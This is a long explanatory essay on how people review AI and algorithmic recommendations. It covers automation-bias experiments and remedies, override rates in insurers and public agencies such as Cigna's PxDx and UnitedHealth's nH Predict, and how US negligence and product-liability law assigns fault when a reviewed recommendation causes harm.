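A remedy must do more than make reviewers suspicious, because a reviewer who trusts nothing will catch every error but also overturn many correct answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the aim as "trust calibration", in which reviewers match their scrutiny to a recommendation's accuracy. Too little trust is a real risk. Mahdavi et al. (2026) found that cardiologists rejected an AI tool's recommendations at high and uneven rates, mostly on the grounds that it could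 not account for a patient's history and other illnesses. Some of those rejections were probably correct, but a reviewer who can always give that reason can also use it to reject good advice.

Explanations of an AI model's predictions helped a little, but they are a weak defence against a bad model. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, systematically biased AI imaging models lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the loss was still about nine points when the predictions came with explanations, an improvement of perhaps two points. With ordinary models and explanations, accuracy was more than four points higher than with no AI, so explanations are compatible with good performance.

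This raises doubts about the FDA's exemption, which relies on such explanations. But the exemption does not cover image analysis, and a physician may find it easier to check a cited guideline than an explanation of how a model read a scan. Wilson and colleagues also note earlier findings that the effect of explanations depends on their type, and that they help more on difficult tasks.

In the knee experiment, clinicians saw the AI's confidence beside each diagnosis, colour-coded for reliability. The experimenters had warned them not to rely on low-confidence answers. The clinicians still made more mistakes on those scans, and in part of the low-confidence range they did worse than they had without the AI.

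*Training* has not prevented automation bias, though these trials provide less evidence on whether training reduces it. The knee clinicians saw examples of both correct and incorrect AI diagnoses before they began, much as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, but wrong answers still misled them. Both groups in the ChatGPT trial had the 20 hours of training, so we can't tell whether it helped physicians catch more of the planted errors.

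In the résumé study, some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates, which is closer to workplace bias training. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it appeared to shift choices away from stereotypes by about 13 percent. But none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so another experiment is needed before this result could justify buying the training.

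*Judging first.* Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the tool's has had mixed results. The aim is to stop the tool from setting their starting point. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that it can reduce overreliance. Schlicker and colleagues expected the same when they assigned half of their physicians to judge each heart sound first, but it made no difference overall. When the AI was always wrong, the physicians who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw its answer straight away.

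This result isn't conclusive, because each group had only 24 physicians and the last ten recordings were strange in more than one way. But it shows that an independent judgement is of little use if the reviewer abandons it as soon as the tool gives a different answer. Schlicker and colleagues think judging first might still be worthwhile to preserve physicians' skills, even though diagnoses would take longer.

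*Withholding weak recommendations.* If reviewers follow unreliable answers despite warnings, the tool could withhold those answers. The knee researchers used their data to identify a range of outputs where the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They then simulated a version of the test that hid the AI's diagnosis for the 16 scans in that range. In the simulation, the AI misled clinicians in 77 readings instead of 132, a 42 percent drop, while helpful corrections fell by only 3 percent. Total mistakes fell from 290 to 265.

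This is the most promising figure for any of the remedies, but it is an estimate. The researchers assumed that clinicians would repeat their earlier unaided answers on those scans, and they chose the range using the same readings they tested it on. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, another simulation, found that withholding predictions helps when the person is better than the model, but that showing all of them is better when the model is better. As models improve, withholding predictions may help in fewer cases. The developer also has to build this remedy into the tool, because a reviewer can't decide to ignore an answer before seeing it.

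*Planted test errors.* An insurer could slip files with known errors into the physician's queue to measure d and keep the physician alert. Researchers in these trials planted errors only to measure reviewers, and did not test whether doing so improves their performance. Planted errors would at least give a deployer information that override rates cannot. The résumé study did this on a small scale by including an unqualified candidate, which identified the 15 percent of trials in which a participant had probably not read the files properly.

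To estimate a catch rate of around 40 percent to within ten points either way, the insurer would need roughly 90 planted errors. At one per working day, a single physician would need more than four months to review them, although ten physicians together could do it in two weeks. The insurer would also need files on which the tool is known to be right, because a physician who overruled everything would pass a test made up only of errors. Because f is small and matters so much, the insurer would need a more precise estimate of it, and getting to within one point could take about 750 of these files.

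More time is not enough by itself. The heart-sound physicians could replay each recording as often as they liked and still missed most of the problems. But Kaya and Bogers's data link deliberation to fairer lists, which suggests that slower review may help in recruitment. *Check the box!*, an experiment on software that preselects job applicants, found that the quality of decisions depended on how intensively people verified the software's output. Reviewers need time to do this, but they also need a reason to verify the output and something to check it against.

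This is a thin basis for the many laws and guidelines that recommend such measures. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined published reviews of the subject and found that they generally present remedies as recommendations or design principles and seldom assess how well those remedies work. The experiments also involve no real patients or applicants who depend on the reviewers. Whether the threat of liability makes people more careful is a separate question.

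### A veto or a conversation

All of these remedies try to improve how the reviewer responds to a finished recommendation. Chiodo and colleagues, who gave the earlier route-planner example, argue that this arrangement itself limits how much a person can correct. They describe it as an "oracle machine", a concept from computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. Here, the outside source is the human reviewer.

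A question counts as "real" only if the person's answer can lead to different final outputs. The power to stop the program does not count. This gives three arrangements:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the accept-or-reject arrangement, the program asks no real questions.
- In *endpoint action*, the program asks exactly one real question at the very end, and the person's reply becomes the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
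- In *involved interaction*, the program asks more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance, and continues its work after each reply. This is a Turing reduction.

With the same person answering, a Turing reduction can solve more problems than a many-one reduction. In other words, someone who can step in only at the end has to supply everything the program lacks in one go, and so needs to be more capable than someone who can contribute along the way.

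In the hip case, a physician who can only block the discharge date can prevent a mistake but can't set a better date. A physician who can choose between day 17, day 21 and day 28 can pick a better one, but only if they already know about the infection. In an involved interaction, the tool might prompt the physician to report anything that had interrupted the patient's physiotherapy. The physician could call the ward, enter the infection and see a new estimate, then ask why it had changed by only two days. Each exchange gives the physician another chance to notice that the tool has missed something, and the correction goes into the calculation instead of just overriding its result.

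The distinction is less sharp for a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting one answer can amount to choosing the other. The heart-sound physicians made this kind of decision, so theirs was an endpoint action. This includes the physicians who judged first, because the AI never received their judgement. Their poor results therefore do not show that a continuing exchange would fail.

The mathematics doesn't show that it would succeed, either. It shows what an arrangement makes possible in theory, but people can't answer every question put to them, as a theoretical oracle could. For example, a fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to a single choice from a list of about a million options, but nobody could use the list. Chiodo and colleagues also warn that in a long exchange the person may get tired, small biases can build up from one step to the next, and many trivial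 interactions can look like close involvement while barely affecting the output.

They sort the ways in which such arrangements fail into five types, which also fit the insurer's office.

| Where the failure lies | Examples from Chiodo and colleagues | In the hip case |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Unexpected inputs, outputs or changes in behaviour | The tool predicts a date without knowing about the infection |
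| The process and workflow | Too little power, time or support for the person | The physician has eight minutes per file |
| The interface | Incomplete or incomprehensible outputs, insufficient training | The screen shows a date and a short summary |
| The person | Automation bias, fatigue, stress, lack of courage | The physician approves by habit after dozens of routine files |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or expectations | The law asks for a signature |

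Explanations, warnings, training and having reviewers judge a case before they see the tool's output mostly change the interface or the reviewer. They don't change the workload an insurer sets or the data a developer chooses, and either could keep even an alert, well-trained physician from reviewing effectively.

One of their cases shows how such failures combine. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019, the alarm system, which did not use AI, detected it and relied on people to confirm it. French fire alarms do not notify the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts. The message on the monitor did not give the fire's exact location. The employee watching it was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised. The guard he sent to check climbed the wrong staircase and searched the attic of the building next door. The employee then called his manager instead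 of the fire brigade, but could not reach him at first. More than half an hour passed between the alarm and the call to the fire brigade. Better training might have shortened the delay, but the employee would still have been working alone with an imprecise message.

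## How often do reviewers overrule tools in real institutions?

Unlike experimenters, institutions usually don't know which of a tool's answers are wrong, so the figure they can most easily report is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers don't follow.

An override rate alone is weak evidence of how well people review a tool's decisions. Suppose two insurers each give a physician 1,000 files, and each physician overrules the tool 20 times, a rate of 2 percent. The first insurer's tool made 20 mistakes, and the physician caught them all. The second insurer's tool made 200 mistakes and the physician caught 20, so 180 patients got the wrong decision. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because some reviewers overrule good advice.

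Time per case helps distinguish the two insurers, since nobody can read a patient's record in two seconds. But it only limits how careful a review could have been, because a physician can spend eight minutes on a file and still misjudge it. Reversals on appeal reveal some bad decisions, but people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who give up, and they often bring evidence that the first reviewer didn't have. The best check is for an independent expert to re-examine a random sample of files, including files where the reviewer agreed with the tool. This is slow and expensive, and most of the public evidence on health insurers consists of timings and appeals.

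### Cigna's denials in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the American insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. PxDx compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a physician on Cigna's staff, to sign the denial.

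According to internal documents, Cigna's physicians denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the physicians signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, and 50 denials took about ten seconds. One physician denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about a year of full-time work at one minute per claim.

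The reporting includes no override rate, but one is hardly needed to judge the reviews. A physician working at that speed could not have known whether the denials were correct, even if all of them were.

In one case, Cigna wrongly refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. His doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found that the test was justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

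Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, according to figures that a congressional committee chair cited in a later ProPublica report. The two groups are not directly comparable, because a patient has more reason to fight for an operation than over a bill for a few hundred dollars. For the same reason, a low appeal rate for PxDx is poor evidence that its denials were right.

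Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient lost care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They said that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial.

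Even by Cigna's account, the directors worked mainly from the information that had triggered the denial. A director could use it to catch a misapplied policy but, like the warehouse manager who rereads the scanner log, would not discover that the code left out something important about the patient.

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He let three of the six named plaintiffs continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under the federal law on employee benefit plans. Two of those three could also continue with a claim under California's unfair competition law. That claim relies on a state requirement, older than SB 1120, that physicians make decisions about medical necessity. According to Courthouse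 News, Drozd rejected a reading of the plan under which it would be enough that "a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling only on whether the complaint could proceed, and made no finding about what the directors did.

One of the three plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the stipulation, the parties asked for the remaining two plaintiffs to have until 29 October to seek permission to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

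### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

The allegations against UnitedHealth closely resemble the hip case. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a tool that predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a suit filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

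The suit is widely cited for the claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces that number to the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals, of which 180 succeeded and 20 failed. Nobody appealed the other 99,800, so on these figures alone, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent. The allegation is still serious, because an insurer that loses nine appeals in ten has good reason to examine the unappealed denials.

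Figures for the whole Medicare Advantage market are less extreme. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent of these denials, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed at least 300,000 denials, nearly a tenth of the total. These figures include decisions made without any predictive tool, so they measure insurers' reviews in general rather than the tools.

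UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is "a guide" to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company also says that medical directors make the decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025).

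In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. To resolve these claims, he reasoned, the court would only have to decide whether UnitedHealthcare had followed its own documents, which referred to decisions by physicians, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). He also excused the plaintiffs from first exhausting Medicare's appeals process, according to DLA Piper (2025).

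The case may produce better evidence than the appeal figures. In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the review they had been promised. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year too late.

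The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class and schedules the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, is being sued separately.

### Clerks, prison staff and police officers

The override rates on record for some European public bodies are low. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person, entered the answers, and could change the profile the software assigned. Clerks changed it in 0.58 percent of cases, according to a 2019 report for AlgorithmWatch by Jędrzej Niklas, who had studied the system with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The government scrapped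 the system that year, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to estimate how likely inmates are to reoffend, and the result can influence decisions on parole and leave. Psychologists and other staff assess an inmate on up to 43 factors, such as criminal history and family support, and the software turns their answers into a risk level. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff departed from that level in 3.2 percent of cases.

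Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a domestic violence victim will be attacked again. Police officers fill in a questionnaire, and the resulting score determines how much protection the victim gets. A 2022 external audit by the consultancy Eticas reported that officers kept the automatic score in about 95 percent of cases. Officers could raise the score but not lower it, so the remaining 5 percent includes only cases where they raised it.

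In all three systems, the reviewer also supplied much of the tool's input, so these rates do not show that the Polish clerks were eight or nine times as careless as the Spanish police. A clerk who expects a profile to be wrong can change an answer before the software calculates it, and that change would not appear in a log of overrides. Prison psychologists who have just scored 43 factors may also agree with the result because it reflects their own assessment.

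The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings of women found that 55 of the victims had received a negligible or low VioGén risk score. Killings are rare, so most women with low scores were never in that danger, and even a careful officer could not have predicted every attack. But unlike a 95 percent acceptance rate, the review identifies specific files in which somebody can now ask what the officer knew and whether the officer could have raised the score.

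### Reviewers who do disagree

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a tool's errors at work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, a tool has given the screener a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, so some families' scores were too high or too low.

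In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores that the screeners should have seen. They found that screeners overruled miscalculated scores more often than correct ones, even where they needed a supervisor's permission to do so. Nobody had planted the errors or asked the screeners to look for any.

The screeners had heard the caller's allegations, which were not part of the score, and they could look up the family's records themselves. If the caller described a serious injury and the score was 3, the screener had a reason to doubt the score. The result is a strong counterexample to the view that people at work simply do what the software recommends. However, it comes from one county, and it does not mean that the screeners caught most of the errors.

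Cheng and colleagues later studied four years of decisions in the same county. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), they estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases were investigated. The screeners' decisions reduced the gap to 9 percent. A smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were better, though the screeners said in interviews that they deliberately allowed for the tool's limitations.

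Judges disagree with tools far more often. Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that if judges had followed the recommendations tied to the scores, they would have released 90 percent of defendants immediately without requiring money. They released only 29 percent this way at the first bail decision, so they departed from the recommendation for at least 61 percent. Release rates rose a little after the reform, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits.

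Reviewers who overrule a tool aren't rubber-stamping it, but they aren't necessarily reviewing it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges' overrides in another American bail system with what would have happened under the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to striking details of a case.

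Judges have the authority to disagree with a tool because the decision is legally theirs, and no productivity manager counts their overrides. The comparison suggests that authority strongly affects how often reviewers overrule a tool, while the accuracy of their overrides depends more on what they know and how they use that knowledge. A regulator who rewarded high override rates, as Wagner's test might encourage, would therefore risk getting more decisions like those of the weaker 90 percent of judges.

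### Workload, targets and the price of disagreeing

Approving a recommendation usually takes less work than rejecting it. The physician in the hip case has 60 files and eight minutes for each. Suppose overruling the tool takes an extra 24 minutes, to phone the ward and write a justification. Five overrides would leave less than six minutes for each of the other 55 files. A conscientious physician would then have to review later patients' files less carefully or stay late.

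At Cigna, short reviews were part of the financial case for the tool. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was often cheaper to pay small claims. PxDx made it cheaper to deny them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. That would not have paid for an ordinary review of each claim. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that manual reviews would have required many more medical directors. Requiring Cigna to review these claims properly might therefore have led it to stop denying them.

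The company also sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled, so a director who opened files would have looked slow.

A target can discourage disagreement more directly. According to internal documents first reported by the health news site STAT, naviHealth aimed in 2023 to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days that nH Predict projected. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, staff could extend one patient's stay, but they would have to offset it with shorter stays for others. The target reportedly applied to the clinical employees who managed patients' stays, and UnitedHealth says that medical directors decide on coverage. Even so, an employee with a strong reason to agree with the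 tool may have prepared the file that a director receives.

The Polish clerks had milder versions of the same problem. Niklas attributed their low override rate to a lack of time, fear of repercussions from their supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* that screeners in Allegheny County also described organisational pressure over how they used the tool. The screeners still overruled wrong scores, so such pressure does not always make reviewers defer to a tool.

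If most judges' overrides are no better than random, requiring a written reason for each might prevent some of the worst. But institutions generally ask for reasons only from people who disagree with the tool, so overruling it takes more work than approving its output. An insurer could instead ask its physicians to write one sentence on every denial, naming the fact in the patient's record that supports it. Approving and overruling the tool would then take closer to the same effort, and an auditor would have something to check.

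### Approving the steps of an AI agent

These pressures increase when the tool is an AI agent, software built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask users for permission as they go. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that people who repeatedly face these requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Agents also produce plans, actions and explanations faster than most users can read them. Research the paper cites on experienced programmers found that some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of the other evidence comes from users' own accounts, and Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position, so the paper does not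 establish how often people approve harmful steps. An approval rate would not establish this either, because someone who correctly approves 99 harmless requests to read a file may have stopped reading by the hundredth, which is a request to delete one. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at the points that matter most, and deployers to rotate the people who supervise agents before their attention fails.

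## Who is liable when a reviewed recommendation causes harm?

Few American laws on human review let an injured person sue, so anyone seeking compensation usually has to rely on tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. The hip patient would find it hard to use tort law against her insurer, because courts disagree on whether an insurer's physician owes a duty of care to someone they never treat, and federal law blocks many state claims against health plans, including most of those brought over nH Predict.

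The routes to liability are easier to follow in a hospital. Suppose the patient is still there after her surgery, and the hospital has licensed the tool to recommend discharge dates. The tool misses her chest infection, a hospital physician approves the date it recommends, and she goes home too weak to manage the stairs and falls. She could sue the physician, the hospital, the developer or all three.

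### The physician

To win a negligence claim against the physician, the patient must prove that the physician owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her injury. The duty is clear, because the physician was treating her. To prove the breach, she will usually need an expert witness to explain what a reasonably competent physician would have done. Using a tool does not lower that standard. If nurses recorded the infection in the hospital's notes and the physician never opened them, the patient has a good claim.

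Her claim is much weaker if the physician could not have found the error. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI’s Human Users*, separates AI that copies human abilities from AI meant to exceed them. Anyone can see that a car's camera has mistaken a bus for a crosswalk, but hospitals often buy decision-support tools to find patterns that physicians can't see. If the tool had used 200 laboratory values and wrongly predicted a quick recovery, the physician would have had nothing to compare the prediction with and would have had to accept or reject it "almost as an article of faith". Even the fall might not prove the tool wrong, since the patient might also have fallen if she had gone home a week later.

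Negligence depends on what a careful person would have done differently. Selbst argues that if it was reasonable for a physician to use the tool, a court cannot call it unreasonable for the physician to miss an error that no human could detect. The court would have to hold the physician liable either for every such error, which is strict liability (liability without fault), or for none. Selbst expects courts to prefer the second option. A tool could then reduce total injuries while leaving the remaining victims without compensation.

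Selbst accepts that some errors are detectable. In one well-known study, a model of pneumonia risk whose rules people could read rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, probably because those patients sought help early and got emergency treatment, but using it to decide who needed care would have been dangerous. A physician who could see that rule and followed it anyway might well be negligent. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, the physician would not have known what to make of it. Experience may also help. Staff at Duke's hospitals developed new intuitions about a sepsis tool as they used it, and courts could eventually draw on such knowledge.

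Some errors are detectable in principle, but only with unusual attention. Programs that warn of dangerous drug interactions produce so many alerts that physicians start to ignore them, and the software records each one they ignore. The law could require exceptional vigilance, which would discourage physicians from using the tools, or only ordinary vigilance, which would leave more patients uncompensated. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the tool was wrong, so an expert witness could honestly testify that most competent radiologists would have made the same mistake.

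### What mock jurors think

In the United States, juries often decide whether a physician was careful enough. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 adults to judge a physician whose patient was harmed after the physician accepted or rejected an AI tool's advice. When the tool recommended standard treatment, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, participants were not similarly lenient toward physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

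In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. If the AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50 percent sided with the patient, compared with about 73 percent if the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were about 64 and 79 percent. Telling participants about the AI's error rate made them more lenient toward the radiologist, at least in the brain-bleed case.

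These participants read short descriptions and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often patients would win real trials. But both experiments suggest that a tool's agreement can help a physician in court. This could weaken the hip patient's case, since her physician did what the tool recommended.

### The hospital

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, which lawyers call vicarious liability. The patient would have to prove that the physician was negligent, but not that the hospital was. If the tool's error was undetectable, the claim against the hospital fails along with the one against the physician. Many physicians in American hospitals are independent contractors rather than employees, so the hospital may deny responsibility for them. Courts often reject that argument when the patient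 reasonably believed the physician was an employee.

She could instead claim that the hospital was negligent in choosing the tool, setting the workload, training the physicians or failing to monitor the results. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026) uses this kind of claim to argue that existing negligence principles are good enough for AI. In its hypothetical example, a health insurer calls its claims-scoring tool advisory, but gives its adjusters heavy caseloads, measures their efficiency, and makes them write a justification whenever they ignore the score. A claimant's treatment is delayed and her condition worsens. According to the article, it wouldn't matter whether any adjuster meant to deny her care, because a court would ask whether the insurer should have foreseen harm from this way of working and whether reliance on the tool was a substantial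 factor in causing it.

Colossus, a program that American insurers adopted in the late 1990s to value injury claims, is a loose precedent. It applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. Insurers called it advisory too, but courts and litigants looked at how much discretion adjusters had in practice. State regulators investigated Allstate's use of the program and reached a multistate settlement with the company.

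This is a good answer to part of Selbst's argument. A hospital can foresee that a physician with eight minutes per patient will miss some errors without foreseeing which ones, so the patient could win without showing that her physician should have caught this one. But suppose the hospital bought a well-tested tool, gave its physicians enough time and checked the results every month. An undetectable error would still injure someone, and nobody would have been negligent. Negligence law has always left some accidents uncompensated, and Selbst worries that AI will make this the usual outcome. The *Colorado Lawyer* article, written by a personal-injury trial attorney, doesn't really answer that concern. It also focuses on organisations that use these tools and says little about companies that only sell them.

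### The developer and the superseding cause

The patient can also sue the developer for negligence. She would have to prove that the developer owed a duty to patients like her, that it failed to take reasonable care in designing or testing the tool or in warning its customers, and that this failure caused her fall. She has never dealt with the company. It holds most of the evidence, and her lawyers would need its test results and complaint records, as well as an expert who can explain them.

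Human review gives the developer an additional defence called superseding cause, in which a later act breaks the legal link between an earlier wrongdoer and the harm. The developer could argue that a licensed physician used independent judgement to discharge the patient, and that this decision caused the fall.

That argument should often fail. Under the Colorado cases that Colorado Lawyer discusses, a later act breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm only if the later act was unforeseeable and fully independent of the earlier one. The article applies this rule to the organisation using the tool, but the same reasoning should apply to the developer. A company that sells discharge recommendations to busy hospitals can foresee that physicians will follow them. The developer's defence would be stronger if the physician had read about the infection and discharged the patient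 anyway, or had used the tool on a child when the instructions limited it to adults.

A developer that loses this argument may still pay little. Many American states let the jury divide fault among the defendants, and in some, each defendant pays only its own share. If the damages were $500,000 and the jury put 70 percent of the fault on the physician, 20 percent on the hospital and 10 percent on the developer, the developer would pay $50,000. The physician's signature gives the jury an obvious person to blame, and the engineers' choice of billing codes is much harder to explain in court.

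Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law expressly preserves other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a developer can still blame the physician. When a physician has approved the recommendation, the developer would probably have chosen that defence anyway, and AB 316 therefore adds little for this patient.

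### What the Hand formula requires

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, then leaving out the precaution is negligent when:

B < P × L

Suppose the discharge tool makes a harmful mistake in 1 of every 1,000 recommendations, and each mistake causes $50,000 of harm. The expected loss is $50 per recommendation. The physician could phone the ward about every patient, which would take $60 worth of time per call. Or the developer could spend $2 million to make the tool take account of nursing notes, which comes to $2 per recommendation over a million recommendations.

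| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss it could prevent | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician phones the ward about every patient | $60 per patient | $50 per patient | No |
| Developer makes the tool use nursing notes | $2 per recommendation | Up to $50 per recommendation | Yes |

If a phone call revealed only 40 percent of mistakes, rather than all of them as the table has it, it would prevent $20 of expected loss and be even harder to justify. But the developer's fix would be worth making even if it prevented only 5 percent of the loss, or $2.50 per recommendation.

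The fix could also change what the physician has to do. Suppose the tool can't correct its own predictions but can use the notes to flag 50 of every 1,000 patients, who account for 80 percent of the expected loss. Their expected loss is $40,000, or $800 each. A $60 phone call about a flagged patient is now clearly required, and a physician who ignores the flag is negligent. Without the flag, the physician would have to make 1,000 calls to find the same 50 patients.

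Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the formula to all three parties. If a hospital uses a tool because it detects what clinicians can't, the burden of checking its output "effectively approaches infinity", and the clinician no longer has to check it under the formula. Htin then relies on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Building a tool that people can understand costs less than having every customer try to compensate for one they can't understand, so on this view the developer will often be the right defendant.

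In a real case, the jury would not have such exact figures. The patient would have to use the developer's documents to prove that the $2 fix was available and would have helped. Courts also generally judge physicians by the standards of their profession rather than by this calculation, so a physician could be liable for skipping a $60 call if competent colleagues always make it.

Htin still prefers negligence to strict liability, arguing that strict liability would discourage innovation, burden open-source developers, and suit fixed products better than ones that change after sale. The disagreement matters most for the harm that remains after everyone has been careful. If the $2 fix prevents 80 percent of the loss, $10 of loss per recommendation remains. Injured patients bear that loss under negligence, whereas under strict liability the developer pays it and could recover the money by adding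 about $10 to the price of each recommendation.

### Is the tool a defective product?

Product liability gives the patient another way to sue the developer. She would have to prove that the tool was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused her injury. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's own design. The classic example is a soda bottle that explodes. The maker is liable however careful it was, but this would rarely help with software, since every copy is normally the same.
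- A *design defect* affects every copy. In many states, the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. That is close to the Hand formula, so the $2 fix would matter here too. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as consumers expect.
- A *failure to warn* means that the maker did not give adequate instructions or disclose a risk. Here, the developer might never have told hospitals that the tool ignored nursing notes.

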